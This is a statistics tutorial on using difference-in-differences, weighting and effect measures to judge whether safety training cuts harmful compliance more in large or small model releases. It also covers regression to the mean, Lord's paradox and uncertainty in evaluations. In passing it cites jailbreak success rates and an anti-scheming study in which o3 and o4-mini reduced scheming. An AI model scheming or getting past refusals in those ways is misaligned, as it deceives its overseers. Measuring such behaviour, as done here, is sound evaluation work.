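The coefficient on size is zero because it refers to the old recipe. If the analyst had coded the old recipe as 1 and the new one as 0, the coefficient would be −10. Neither value is the average over all eight releases. Centring subtracts the covariate's mean, here 0.5, from each value. The coefficient on size then becomes 0 − 10 × 0.5 = −5 under either coding, which matches the causal interaction calculated earlier for this scenario. The regression without a product term doesn't need centring because its coefficient on size is the same at every value of X.

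Centring also affects the bootstrap, which draws many samples of releases from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to measure uncertainty. Xu and colleagues advise drawing from the original covariates and centring them again in each sample. Suppose six of the eight releases in a bootstrap sample have the new recipe. The mean of X is then 0.75, and the re-centred coefficient is −7.5. An analyst who had centred only once, before drawing the samples, would get −5 from this sample and from every other sample that contained all four combinations of size and recipe. The estimate would appear to have no uncertainty, even though the average depends on a mix of recipes that could have been different.

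The R package fdid, which implements the framework, includes the same allowance in its standard errors. According to its tutorial chapter *Binary G*, the formula adds the squared product coefficient times the variance of the covariate, divided by the number of units. For the eight releases this term is 100 × 0.286 / 8 = 3.6, so the mix of recipes alone would give a standard error of about √3.6 = 1.9 points.

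### Weighting instead of adjusting

A developer can also account for the recipe by weighting the releases, as VanderWeele does to fit his separate models for effect modification and interaction. (The model for effect modification went to print with a stray subscript that set G as well as conditioning on it, and an erratum removed it.) Both need a weight for the treatment:

wZ = P(Z = z | G = g) / P(Z = z | G = g, X = x),

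where z, g and x are the unit's own values. A unit counts for more if its treatment was unusual for units with its covariates. Only the model for interaction also needs a weight for the modifier:

wG = P(G = g) / P(G = g | X = x).

The analyst multiplies the two weights and fits the same regression, with robust standard errors. The probabilities in the numerators are optional, but VanderWeele notes that they tend to make the estimates more precise.

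When every release receives the intervention, both probabilities in wZ are 1, so the treatment weight is always 1 and has no effect. The model a + bz + cg + dzg cannot be fitted to the after scores alone, because z is always 1 and the last two terms merge into (c + d)g. For the small and large groups in the invented data, c + d is −20, the gap between their after scores, which combines the initial difference between the groups with the difference in improvement. Adding the before scores as rows with z = 0 separates these into c = −10 and d = −10, provided that the assumptions about anticipation and trends allow the before scores to be used as untreated scores.

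Half of all the releases are large, but only a quarter of those with the old recipe are, so L1's remaining weight, for size, is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.

| Releases | Size and recipe | Weight | ΔY |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S3 | Small, old | 0.67 | −20 |
| S4 | Small, new | 2 | −40 |
| L1 | Large, old | 2 | −20 |
| L2 to L4 | Large, new | 0.67 | −40 |

The unweighted DID is −10. With weights, both groups average −30, so the DID is zero, the same as when the developer compared releases within each recipe. The weighted DID needs the same assumptions as that comparison, and it relies heavily on S4 and L1, each of which has half of its group's weight.

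For a continuous measure of size, the probabilities in wG become probability densities. The developer would have to estimate the whole distribution of sizes for each recipe, which is hardly possible with four releases per recipe.

### The famine data

Xu and colleagues apply these regressions to the 921 counties in their famine study. The binary version of social capital divides the counties at the median number of genealogy books per head, and the continuous version is a logarithm. ΔY is a county's average mortality during 1958 to 1961 minus its mortality in 1957. This difference averaged 8.4 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

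The table gives the estimates in deaths per 1,000 people a year, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. The last two columns adjust for the nine county characteristics. The rows for 1954–56 are placebo comparisons.

| Factor and years compared with 1957 | No covariates | Covariates with products | Covariates without products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 1958–61 (famine) | −2.32 (−3.75 to −0.83) | −2.92 (−4.29 to −1.39) | −2.79 (−4.12 to −1.31) |
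| Binary, 1954–56 | 0.32 (−0.10 to 0.72) | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.78) | 0.33 (−0.06 to 0.75) |
| Binary, 1962–66 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.40) | −0.51 (−0.90 to −0.11) | −0.49 (−0.86 to −0.11) |
| Continuous, 1958–61 (famine) | −5.85 (−7.74 to −4.01) | −5.14 (−8.96 to −0.57) | −10.11 (−13.06 to −6.96) |
| Continuous, 1954–56 | 1.02 (−0.04 to 1.99) | −0.51 (−2.03 to 0.87) | 0.69 (−0.41 to 1.72) |
| Continuous, 1962–66 | −1.82 (−2.73 to −0.99) | −1.35 (−2.43 to −0.26) | −1.84 (−2.67 to −0.97) |

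With the binary factor, the choice of method makes little difference to the estimate. *Binary G* reports estimates from three more methods: −2.51 from inverse probability weighting, −2.47 from a method that combines weighting with an outcome model, and −3.12 from entropy balancing, which reweights the low-capital counties until their average characteristics match those of the high-capital ones.

The same chapter contains two reasons for caution. First, the placebo estimate is an average over 1954 to 1956, and the figure for 1954 alone is 1.05 (interval 0.42 to 1.68), so mortality fell faster in the high-capital counties between 1954 and 1957. The figures for 1955 and 1956 are close to zero, which looks more like a single unusual year than a steady difference in trends, but the yearly figures are less reassuring than the average. Second, counties in the same province shared a government and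 may not be independent. When the standard errors allow for this, the interval for the estimate without products widens from [−4.28, −1.33] to [−5.85, 0.25], which includes zero.

With the continuous factor, leaving out the products almost doubles the estimate, from −5.14 to −10.11. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the difference. If the simpler regression were correct, both would be estimating the same number and should differ only by chance. The size of the gap suggests that the relationship between social capital and mortality varies with the other county characteristics, or that it isn't a straight line. (The two intervals overlap, but both estimates come from the same counties, so a proper test would bootstrap the difference between them.)

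The two regressions average the slopes differently. Suppose half of a developer's releases use each recipe, and a tenfold increase in size adds 2 points to the improvement with the old recipe and 12 with the new one. The regression with products and a centred covariate gives the plain average, −7. Without products, OLS gives more weight to the recipe whose releases vary more in size. If the variance of G is four times as large among the new-recipe releases, the coefficient is

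(1 × (−2) + 4 × (−12)) / 5 = −10.

Something similar may have happened in the famine data, where counties in which social capital varied a lot would have had the most influence on the estimate of −10.11. The estimate of −5.14 isn't necessarily right either, because the regression with products also assumes straight lines. That regression has 20 coefficients instead of 11, which helps explain its wider interval. The continuous results support the conclusion that mortality rose less where social capital was higher, but they don't give a reliable figure for how much less.

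The coefficient is also difficult to translate into ordinary units. Xu and colleagues say that, with the products included, 10% more genealogy books per head corresponds to 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 people a year, if the relationship is linear and the effect constant. This figure comes from multiplying the coefficient by the natural logarithm of 1.1, about 0.095. But they explain in the package manual that the factor is the logarithm of one plus the density, because 45% of the counties have no genealogy books and zero has no logarithm. Multiplying by 0.095 therefore works only where the density is much greater than one. At a density of 0.5, adding 10% raises the factor by 0.033, which corresponds to 0.17 fewer deaths. With model size, there is no need to add one before taking the logarithm, because every model has parameters.

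### What a dozen releases can support

Twenty coefficients are manageable with 921 counties. A regression with k covariates and their products with size has 2k + 2 coefficients, so with five covariates, a developer with twelve releases would have as many coefficients as releases. The regression would then fit every release perfectly, whatever the data, and the error could not be estimated. Even with just the recipe and the release date as covariates, there are six coefficients, or two releases for each.

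Size and release date may also be nearly collinear, meaning one almost determines the other. If their correlation is r, including the date multiplies the variance of the size coefficient by 1/(1 − r²), assuming the date does not help to explain ΔY. With a correlation of 0.95 this is about 10, so a standard error of 2 points becomes 6.4. Leaving out the date would make the estimate look precise again, but the size coefficient would then include the effect of whatever the developer learned about safety training over time. Small models released late would help much more than a different statistical method. A developer that launches several sizes together, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, has less of this problem.

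Sometimes no large model uses the old recipe. Without L1, the invented old-recipe releases would have at most 10 billion parameters. If size were then recorded only as small or large, the regression without a product term would rely entirely on the new-recipe releases, and the regression with a product term could not produce an estimate.

Using log size hides this gap, because the software can extend a line to sizes with no data. Suppose S3 had changed by −24 points instead of −20. The old-recipe line would slope down by 4 points per tenfold increase in size, and the regression would predict a change of −32 for an old-recipe model with 1,000 billion parameters. A four-point fluctuation in one release would shift the prediction by 12 points at a size the developer never tried with that recipe. Xu and colleagues rule this out with an overlap condition, which for a continuous factor requires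 every size to be possible at every value of the covariates. The easiest way to look for gaps is to plot size against each covariate.

The true relationship between size and improvement may also be curved. Suppose safety training changes harmful compliance by −10, −30, −38 and −40 points in models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters. The best straight line has a slope of −9.8 points per tenfold increase in size. This is about half the actual change from 1 to 10 billion parameters and almost five times the change from 100 to 1,000 billion. Extended to 10,000 billion, the line predicts a fall of 54 points, which is impossible for a release whose harmful compliance starts at 50%.

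A curve can also make an irrelevant covariate look important. Suppose the smallest of these four models used the old recipe, the other three used the new one, and the recipe had no effect. A regression on size and recipe would attribute 16 points of improvement to the new recipe and only 5 to each tenfold increase in size. The recipe changed where the curve began to flatten, so the recipe term fits the part of the curve that a straight line in size cannot.

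For a curved relationship, Xu and colleagues define an incremental effect, the slope at a particular size. Estimating it requires extra terms, such as the square of G, and each adds a coefficient to estimate. With a dozen releases, it is usually better to plot ΔY against log size, marking each release's recipe, and fit a regression with size and one covariate chosen in advance. If adding the product term changes the size coefficient as much as it did in the famine data, the developer should report both estimates.

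### Using the fdid package

Lipkovitz, Liu and Xu, in *fdid*, describe the package's two main functions. The first, fdid_prepare(), takes data with one row per unit and time and puts each unit on a single row. The second, fdid(), calculates the changes and runs the chosen analysis. For a table called releases, in which test 1 is an earlier checkpoint, test 2 the before score and test 3 the after score, the code would be:

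```r
library(fdid)
s <- fdid_prepare(data = releases, Y_label = "score",
                  X_labels = c("recipe", "date"), G_label = "large",
                  unit_label = "release", time_label = "test")
fit <- fdid(s, tr_period = 3, ref_period = 2, method = "ols2")
summary(fit)
plot(fit, type = "raw")
```

The column large contains 0 or 1, and recipe and date are numbers. The setting "ols2" includes the products and centres the covariates automatically. The default, "ols1", leaves the products out, and "did" uses no covariates. In the summary, the "Event" row is the main estimate and the "Pre-Event" row is the placebo comparison between the first two tests. The developer can put log size in the G column instead, but *Continuous G* says only these three methods are then available.

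Some of the package's defaults suit large panels better than a dozen releases. If a covariate varies over time, fdid_prepare() averages it over all the tests, including those after the intervention, so it is safer to supply only characteristics fixed before the intervention. By default, the package also drops any release with a missing score, even if only the placebo score is missing.

The source code, *R/fdid.R* (Lipkovitz and Liu, 2026), shows other limits. For "ols2" and the weighting methods, the standard 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. That multiplier is correct for large samples, but with twelve releases and six coefficients the usual one is 2.45. The weighting methods estimate the probability of each size with a random forest, an average of many decision trees, and twelve rows are very little data for fitting one. The code also allows estimated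 probabilities as low as one in a million, so a single release could in principle receive a weight of a million.

The bootstrap draws individual rows, even if the user has asked for clustering at a higher level, such as the developer. With the eight invented releases, 59% of bootstrap samples would also leave out S4 (the only small model with the new recipe), L1 (the only large model with the old recipe) or both. The regression with a product of binary size and recipe could not be estimated from these samples.

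## Percentage points, ratios or odds

The comparisons so far have all been in percentage points, but other effect measures can rank the same two releases differently. Suppose that safety training lowers harmful compliance from 60% to 30% in a small release and from 20% to 6.7% in a large one, and that nothing else changes between the tests.

| Effect measure | Small release | Large release | Larger improvement |
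|---|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | −30 | −13.3 | Small |
| Risk ratio (after ÷ before) | 0.50 | 0.33 | Large |
| Same ratio for requests not fulfilled | 1.75 | 1.17 | Small |
| Odds ratio | 0.29 | 0.29 | Neither |

Odds are the percentage fulfilled divided by the percentage not fulfilled. For the small release, the odds fall from 60/40, or 1.5, to 30/70, or 0.43. For the large release, they fall from 0.25 to 0.071. The odds ratio is exactly 2/7 for both releases.

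The third row uses the same answers as the second but counts the good outcomes (40% to 70%, and 80% to 93.3%). Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, point out that risk ratios are not symmetric when good and bad outcomes are swapped, whereas the swap only inverts an odds ratio, here from 2/7 to 7/2. Some safety tests report violations and others report refusals, so a developer who compares risk ratios could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it chose.

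Anthropic's figures for browser agents show a similar pattern. The improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate by three percentage points more for Haiku 4.5 than for the larger Opus 4.5. But the rate fell to 20% of its original level for Haiku and 17.5% for Opus, so by risk ratio the safeguards helped Opus slightly more.

### Some measure always shows a difference

VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use an older study of lung cancer to show how measures can disagree:

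| Risk of lung cancer | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| Smoker | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

Measured as risk differences, the interaction is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = 0.0299, so the two exposures together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. Measured as risk ratios, the joint effect is 40.9 and the separate effects are 8.6 and 6.1. Dividing the joint ratio by the product of the separate ratios gives 0.78, which is below 1 and therefore a negative interaction. Odds ratios give almost the same figure, 0.80, because the disease is rare.

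If both factors affect the outcome, there has to be an interaction on at least one of these measures. Let p00 be the risk with neither factor, p10 and p01 the risks with one, and p11 the risk with both. No interaction in differences means that p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. No interaction in ratios means that p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Putting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

(p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) = 0,

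which is possible only if one of the factors has no effect on its own. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some measure is "relatively uninteresting", because it only confirms that both factors matter.

The same algebra applies to effect modification. If small and large releases would have had different scores without the intervention, and the intervention works, its effect must differ between them in percentage points, in ratios or in both. A developer who tries several measures can therefore always find a difference to report.

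An earlier result also depends on the choice of scale. In the invented data, large and small releases with the same data recipe improved by the same number of points, so the adjusted DID was zero. With the old recipe, the small releases went from 60% to 40%, a ratio of 0.67, and the large ones from 50% to 30%, a ratio of 0.60. With the new recipe, the ratios were 0.33 for small releases and 0.20 for large ones. In that scenario, size has a causal interaction with the intervention in ratios but not in points, because the same number of points is a bigger share of a lower starting rate.

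An intervention that helps one group and harms the other is an exception. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative or crossover interaction and note that it doesn't depend on the measure. Their example is a breast cancer trial in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen and all other patients did better with it. A safeguard that lowered harmful compliance in large releases and raised it in small ones would show opposite effects in percentage points, ratios and odds.

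### What each measure suits

Percentage points suit decisions about preventing harm. If each release receives 1,000 harmful requests, the training in the opening example prevents 300 harmful answers from the small release and 133 from the large one. A developer who could train only one of them should choose the small one, although the large one has the better risk ratio. (The number of requests matters too. If the large release received three times as many, training it would prevent 400.)

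VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument with 100 doses of a drug. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group, 2.5 against 2.25, but the doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second. In the lung cancer data, asbestos multiplies the risk of non-smokers by more than that of smokers, but removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

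Ratios are more useful for predicting what an intervention will do at a different starting rate if it removes a roughly constant share of the harm. Colnet and colleagues describe a treatment for high blood pressure that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a 20% risk and in patients with a 1.5% risk. The risk fell by 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 points in the second, so doctors would have to treat 13 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, and 167 in the second. An external filter that catches half of all harmful answers, whichever model writes them, would also have a constant ratio. If a new release gave harmful answers 10% of the time without the filter, the developer could expect 5% with it, whereas a fixed reduction of 30 points would be impossible.

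A harmful intervention may multiply the rate of good outcomes, rather than bad ones, by a constant. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have lived, and so multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 5/6. A jailbreak that gets past one refusal in six would likewise multiply a model's refusal rate by 5/6. It would add 15 percentage points to the harmful compliance rate of a model that starts at 10%, but only 10 points for a model that starts at 40%.

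There is some evidence that ratios vary less across settings. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses, in which effects differed detectably between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They are unsure whether the effects varied less as odds ratios or the tests were less able to detect the variation. Colnet and colleagues prefer the risk difference for applying results to a new population, because it requires adjusting only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, not for everything that changes the starting risk. For percentages, though, they find that this works only at some starting risks.

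Log-odds are convenient for regression. They can take any value, so a model that is linear in log-odds never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%, and all standard software can fit a logistic regression. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that this convenience is the main reason medical papers report interactions as odds ratios.

However, an overall odds ratio may not equal the average of the odds ratios for each type of prompt. Suppose that the opening figures came from one release and two equally common types of prompt, with harmful compliance falling from 60% to 30% on one type and from 20% to 6.7% on the other. Overall, it falls from 40% to 18.3%. This change of −21.7 points is the average of −30 and −13.3, but the odds ratio is 0.34 overall and 0.29 for each type. If a second release starts at 40% on both types and also has an odds ratio of 0.29 on each, it ends at 16%, and its overall odds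 ratio is 0.29. The overall odds ratios make the two releases appear to respond differently, even though the odds ratio is the same for every type of prompt in both.

Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Because of it, Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, advise reporting risk ratios instead of odds ratios where possible. They add that odds ratios may exaggerate interactions when the outcome is common. Harmful compliance is often common before safety training.

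### Trends that are parallel in one measure only

The DID equals effect modification only if trends are parallel, and trends that are parallel in points are generally not parallel in log-odds. Suppose that, without any safety training, other tuning would have lowered harmful compliance by ten points in both releases, from 60% to 50% in the small one and from 20% to 10% in the large one. In log-odds, these drops are 0.41 and 0.81. If the safety training did nothing, the DID in points would correctly be zero, but the DID in log-odds would be −0.41, and an analyst might conclude that the training worked better in the large release.

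The reverse can also happen. If other tuning lowered both releases' log-odds by 0.81, the small release would go from 60% to 40% and the large one from 20% to 10%. The trends would be parallel in log-odds, but the DID in percentage points would be +10 even though the training had no effect.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, identify when the choice of measure does not matter. Trends are parallel under every order-preserving transformation of the scores in essentially three situations: the groups are as good as randomly assigned, the distribution of untreated scores in each group stays the same over time, or the population is a mixture of units of these two kinds. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, judges that most applications are unlikely to meet these conditions.

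Release size is rarely as good as randomly assigned. The second condition is more plausible, because it holds if only the intervention changes between the two tests. This is nearly true of a safeguard that the developer can switch off and on. If a training stage mixes safety examples with other material, more than the intervention changes, so the developer needs a reason to expect parallel trends in the particular measure it uses.

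The conditions can sometimes be tested. Roth and Sant'Anna assumed that the choice of measure did not matter and calculated the distribution of wages that American states with minimum-wage increases would have had without them. With 2007 as the starting year, the calculation gave a negative share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible. With 2010 as the starting year, they found no clear contradiction, though they caution that this does not prove the choice is harmless. The test requires untreated scores at the later date, so a developer who applies the intervention to every release could run it only on a period before the intervention. A dozen releases would also give only a rough estimate of the distribution.

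### Floors and ceilings

A release that starts at 20% cannot drop by 30 points. When large releases start lower, this limit alone can make the DID in points positive, as though the intervention worked less well on larger releases. In OpenAI's anti-scheming study, the difference in starting rates had the opposite effect, because o3 started higher than o4-mini and had the larger drop. The drops differed by 4.2 points, but the ratios were nearly equal, since about 3% of the original rate remained in both models.

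Ratios and odds avoid the limit but become unstable near it. Suppose a release's rate of harmful answers starts at 20% and falls to one in 200 prompts. The odds ratio is 0.020, but with two harmful answers it would be 0.040. One more harmful answer doubles the odds ratio, while the change in percentage points moves only from −19.5 to −19. With no harmful answers, the log-odds are minus infinity. Analysts often add half an answer to each count to avoid this, but the estimate then depends partly on that correction.

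The same problem occurs near 100%. If two base models fulfil 98% and 99.8% of harmful requests, they differ by 1.8 percentage points, but the first refuses ten times as often as the second.

No effect measure can reveal a difference that the test was too easy or too hard to detect. Both releases may refuse every prompt after the intervention even though one is much more robust. The developer needs prompts on which neither group's refusal rate is close to 0% or 100% in either test. It should choose them before comparing the groups, since it could otherwise pick prompts that favour one size.

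### The before score as a modifier

The intervention may also work differently in releases that start at different levels. If it always halves harmful compliance, a release that starts at 60% improves by 30 percentage points and one that starts at 20% improves by 10. The before score therefore modifies the effect when it is measured in percentage points but not when it is measured as a ratio.

Regressing each release's change on its before score is a natural way to look for this, but random error in the before score produces a relationship even when there is none. A release with an unusually high score on the first test was probably a little unlucky, and it probably won't be as unlucky on the second. Its score therefore tends to fall even if the intervention has no effect, which is called regression to the mean.

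The size of the false relationship is easy to calculate. Suppose that the releases' true starting rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, that each test adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, and that the intervention lowers every rate by the same amount. The noise in the before score enters the change with a minus sign, so the covariance between the two is −3² = −9. The variance of the measured before score is 6² + 3² = 45. The slope is

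−9 / 45 = −0.20.

Each extra ten points on the first test thus predicts two more points of improvement, entirely because of noise. With more noise, the pattern can look very convincing. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* explains, in a debate about stroke patients, that if first and second scores are unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between the first score and the change is −0.71.

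Noise matters less for a plain comparison of small and large releases because it averages out within each group. It becomes a problem again if the developer adjusts for the before score. Suppose that the figures above describe the variation within each size group and that large releases truly start ten points lower. A regression of the change on size and the before score would estimate 0.20 × 10 = 2 extra points of improvement for large releases, although the intervention has the same effect on every release. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* found false effects of this kind in simulations of a more elaborate model, and they did not necessarily disappear when the measurements were highly reliable.

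The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts at random into two sets. The developer uses the first set only to measure the starting rate and the second only to measure the change. Noise in the first set's scores is then unrelated to the change, so the expected slope in the example is zero. However, halving the number of prompts makes each score noisier. If the noise comes entirely from the limited number of prompts, its variance doubles to 18, and a real slope of −0.30 would appear as −0.30 × 36/54 = −0.20. The split also fails if something disturbs both sets, such as a grader that was too strict on the day of the first test.

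Repeating the first test also helps. Averaging four independent runs cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 1.5 and the false slope from −0.20 to −0.06. A developer who knows the variance of the noise can also correct for it. In the example, adding the variance of 9 to the covariance of −9 gives zero. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* found that Blomqvist's method, a correction of this type, was accurate in simulations when the noise was estimated accurately. It recommends a random-effects model when there are more than two tests.

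Another method, due to Oldham, compares the change with the average of the before and after scores. In the example this gives a correlation of zero, because both scores contain the same amount of noise. However, the method works only if nothing else makes the after scores more spread out. If the intervention's effect varies between releases for reasons unrelated to their before scores, the after scores will vary more than the before scores, and the method will show a relationship that does not exist.

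### Lord's paradox

A developer could compare the changes in small and large releases, or compare their after scores while adjusting for their before scores. The two analyses can disagree even without noise. Frederic Lord described this puzzle in 1967, using an invented university that wanted to know how its dining-hall food affected students' weight. Wainer and Brown (2004), in *Two Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences*, retell it with two dining rooms. One statistician finds that average weight did not change in either room between September and June, and concludes that the rooms had the same effect. The other compares students who weighed the same in September and finds that those in Room B weighed more in June.

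Wainer and Brown found the same disagreement in real data. They ranked 400 American medical students, half of them white and half Black, on an admission test and again on a licensing exam. White students rose by 19 places on average and Black students fell by 19, a difference of 38. Adjusting for the first rank reduced the difference to 18.

Holland and Rubin conclude in *On Lord's Paradox* that both of Lord's statisticians describe the data correctly. To claim that the food, or medical school, caused the difference, each must assume what would have happened without it. Every student in these examples received the treatment, so no data can test either assumption.

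For releases, both analyses estimate the difference in the intervention's effect by taking the gap between large and small releases on the second test and subtracting the gap that would have existed without the intervention. They fill in that second gap differently:

- Comparing changes assumes that each release would have kept its before score. (A shift common to both groups would cancel out, so parallel trends is enough.)
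- Adjusting for the before score assumes that each release would have scored a + b × (its before score), with the same a and b for both groups. The slope b comes from the observed relationship between before and after scores among releases of the same size.

In the invented data, the gap was −10 points on the first test and −20 on the second. The estimate then depends on b:

| Slope b | Assumed gap without the intervention | Estimated difference in effect |
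|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −8 | −12 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −15 |
| 0 | 0 | −20 |

The slope within each group of the invented releases happens to be 1, so both analyses give −10. With the noise from the earlier calculation, the slope would be 0.8, because the slope for the after score is always one more than the slope for the change.

The choice therefore depends on whether the gap between small and large releases would have shrunk without the intervention. If the large releases start lower because of lasting differences in size or training data, we have no reason to expect the gap to shrink, and comparing changes is better. Random noise lowers b but doesn't shrink the true gap. Adjustment makes more sense if the before scores reflect temporary conditions and both groups would have moved towards a common level as those conditions faded.

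Statisticians still disagree about the general case. *The Book of Why*, a popular book on causal inference, declared the second statistician "unambiguously correct". Senn (2019), in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, replies that this holds only under an untestable assumption and that the standard error would almost certainly be wrong anyway. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) criticises both methods. Adjusting for the first measurement removes part of the group's effect if the group affects that measurement, and a change score does not generally measure a causal effect.

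That criticism is correct for a developer who wants to know the total effect of size on harmful compliance, because size also affects the before score, and subtracting that score removes that part of the effect. In analyses of effect modification and causal interaction, the before score is only a substitute for the missing untreated score, so the criticism does not apply in the same way.

### What to report

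Readers can calculate any of these measures if they have the average before and after scores for small and large releases. For the invented data, a compact report would look like this:

| | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small releases | 60 | 35 | −25 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Large releases | 50 | 15 | −35 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Large compared with small | | | −10 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

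The last row gives the DID and, for the two ratios, the large releases' figure divided by the small releases' figure. The large releases improved more on all three measures. The ratios here are calculated from the group averages. Averaging each release's own ratio would give slightly different numbers, so the report should state which method the developer used.

This layout follows Knol and VanderWeele, who recommend reporting results for every combination of the two factors, the treatment's effect within each group, and the interaction as both a difference and a ratio, with confidence intervals. They also recommend listing the confounders adjusted for. For a claim of causal interaction, these should include differences between small and large releases, such as the recipe.

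Few medical papers meet this standard. In a survey of 225 studies that Knol and VanderWeele cite, 61% examined effect modification or interaction, but only 11% gave both the separate and the joint effects of the two factors. Among 75 studies checked for a measure of interaction based on differences, only one reported it.

If a publication gives only risk ratios, readers can still find the direction of the interaction in percentage points, as long as all the ratios use the same reference group. In this section's opening example, dividing every rate by the small release's rate before training gives 1 before and 0.50 after for the small release, and 0.33 before and 0.11 after for the large one. The "relative excess risk due to interaction" is 0.11 − 0.33 − 0.50 + 1 = 0.28, which is positive, so the training removed fewer points from the large release. Multiplying the unrounded value by the reference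 rate of 60% gives the difference of 16.7 points, but VanderWeele and Knol warn that only the sign is informative without that rate.

Readers could not do this calculation from only a separate ratio for each group (0.50 and 0.33). Those ratios also would not show that the small release still fulfils 30% of harmful requests after training, more than the large release did before training.

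## Uncertainty with few releases and many prompts

A DID of −10 percentage points is hard to interpret without an interval. The interval for the invented data can be narrow or wide, depending on whether the analyst treats prompts or releases as the independent observations.

### Two standard errors for the same ten points

Suppose the developer gave each release 1,000 prompts in each test. A rate p measured on n independent prompts has variance p(1 − p)/n. S1 went from 60% to 40%, so each of its scores has variance 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.00024. The change between them has twice that variance, 0.00048, or 4.8 squared percentage points.

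The same calculation for every release gives an average variance of 4.60 among the small releases and 3.70 among the large ones. Averaging four releases divides each figure by four:

SE = √(4.60/4 + 3.70/4) = √2.07 = 1.4 points.

The 95% interval is −10 ± 1.96 × 1.44, or −12.8 to −7.2, and the difference looks well established.

Now count each release as one observation. The small releases changed by −20, −20, −20 and −40. Their deviations from the average of −25 are 5, 5, 5 and −15, the squares add up to 300, and the variance is 300/3 = 100. The large releases also have a variance of 100, so

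SE = √(100/4 + 100/4) = √50 = 7.1 points.

With eight releases and two estimated group averages, there are six degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96. The interval is −27.3 to +7.3.

Both calculations are correct. The standard error of 1.4 describes the uncertainty if a developer retested the same eight releases on new prompts, while 7.1 describes the uncertainty about what eight other releases would show. A claim about size needs the larger figure because size varies only between releases. With a million prompts, we would know very precisely that the two large releases, L1 and L2, changed by −20 and −40 points, but we still wouldn't know how a third large release would change.

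A permutation test reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a normal distribution. If size is unrelated to the change, the labels "small" and "large" are interchangeable, and we can recalculate the DID for each of the 70 ways to call four of the eight releases large. Four releases changed by −20 and four by −40, so only the number of −40s in the "large" group matters:

| Releases with −40 in the "large" group | Number of labellings | DID |
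|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +20 |
| 1 | 16 | +10 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | −10 |
| 4 | 1 | −20 |

The DID is at least ten points in either direction in 1 + 16 + 16 + 1 = 34 labellings, so p = 34/70 = 0.49. (The t-test gives 0.21. The permutation figure is higher mainly because 32 of the 34 labellings tie exactly with the observed result.)

With four releases on each side, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three on each side, it is 2/20, or 0.10, so no result could reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Even a low p-value would show only that size and change are associated, because the developer did not assign sizes at random.

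### Layers of variation

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, a machine-learning paper with data at three levels, gives a formula that explains the gap between the two standard errors. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) has training seeds at the top level; here releases take their place. With m releases, K prompts per release and N answers per prompt, the variance of the average is

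σ²(release)/m + σ²(prompt)/(mK) + σ²(answer)/(mKN).

An analyst who treats every answer as independent divides all three variances by mKN. The release term then comes out KN times too small.

The lowest layer of uncertainty is the sampled answer, because a model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces only prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which question difficulty is evenly spread. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are,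 because this can change the average score and increase the variance between questions.

The grader is another source of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. Testing more prompts averages out the disagreements over particular answers, but not the general differences between the judges. A judge's general strictness cancels out of a DID, so Messing's percentages do not carry over directly, but leniency towards the way large models phrase partial refusals would bias the DID. The same judge graded all eight releases, so this error doesn't show up in the spread between them, and the 7.1 doesn't include it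 either. The developer can check for it by having other judges grade the saved answers and recalculating the DID.

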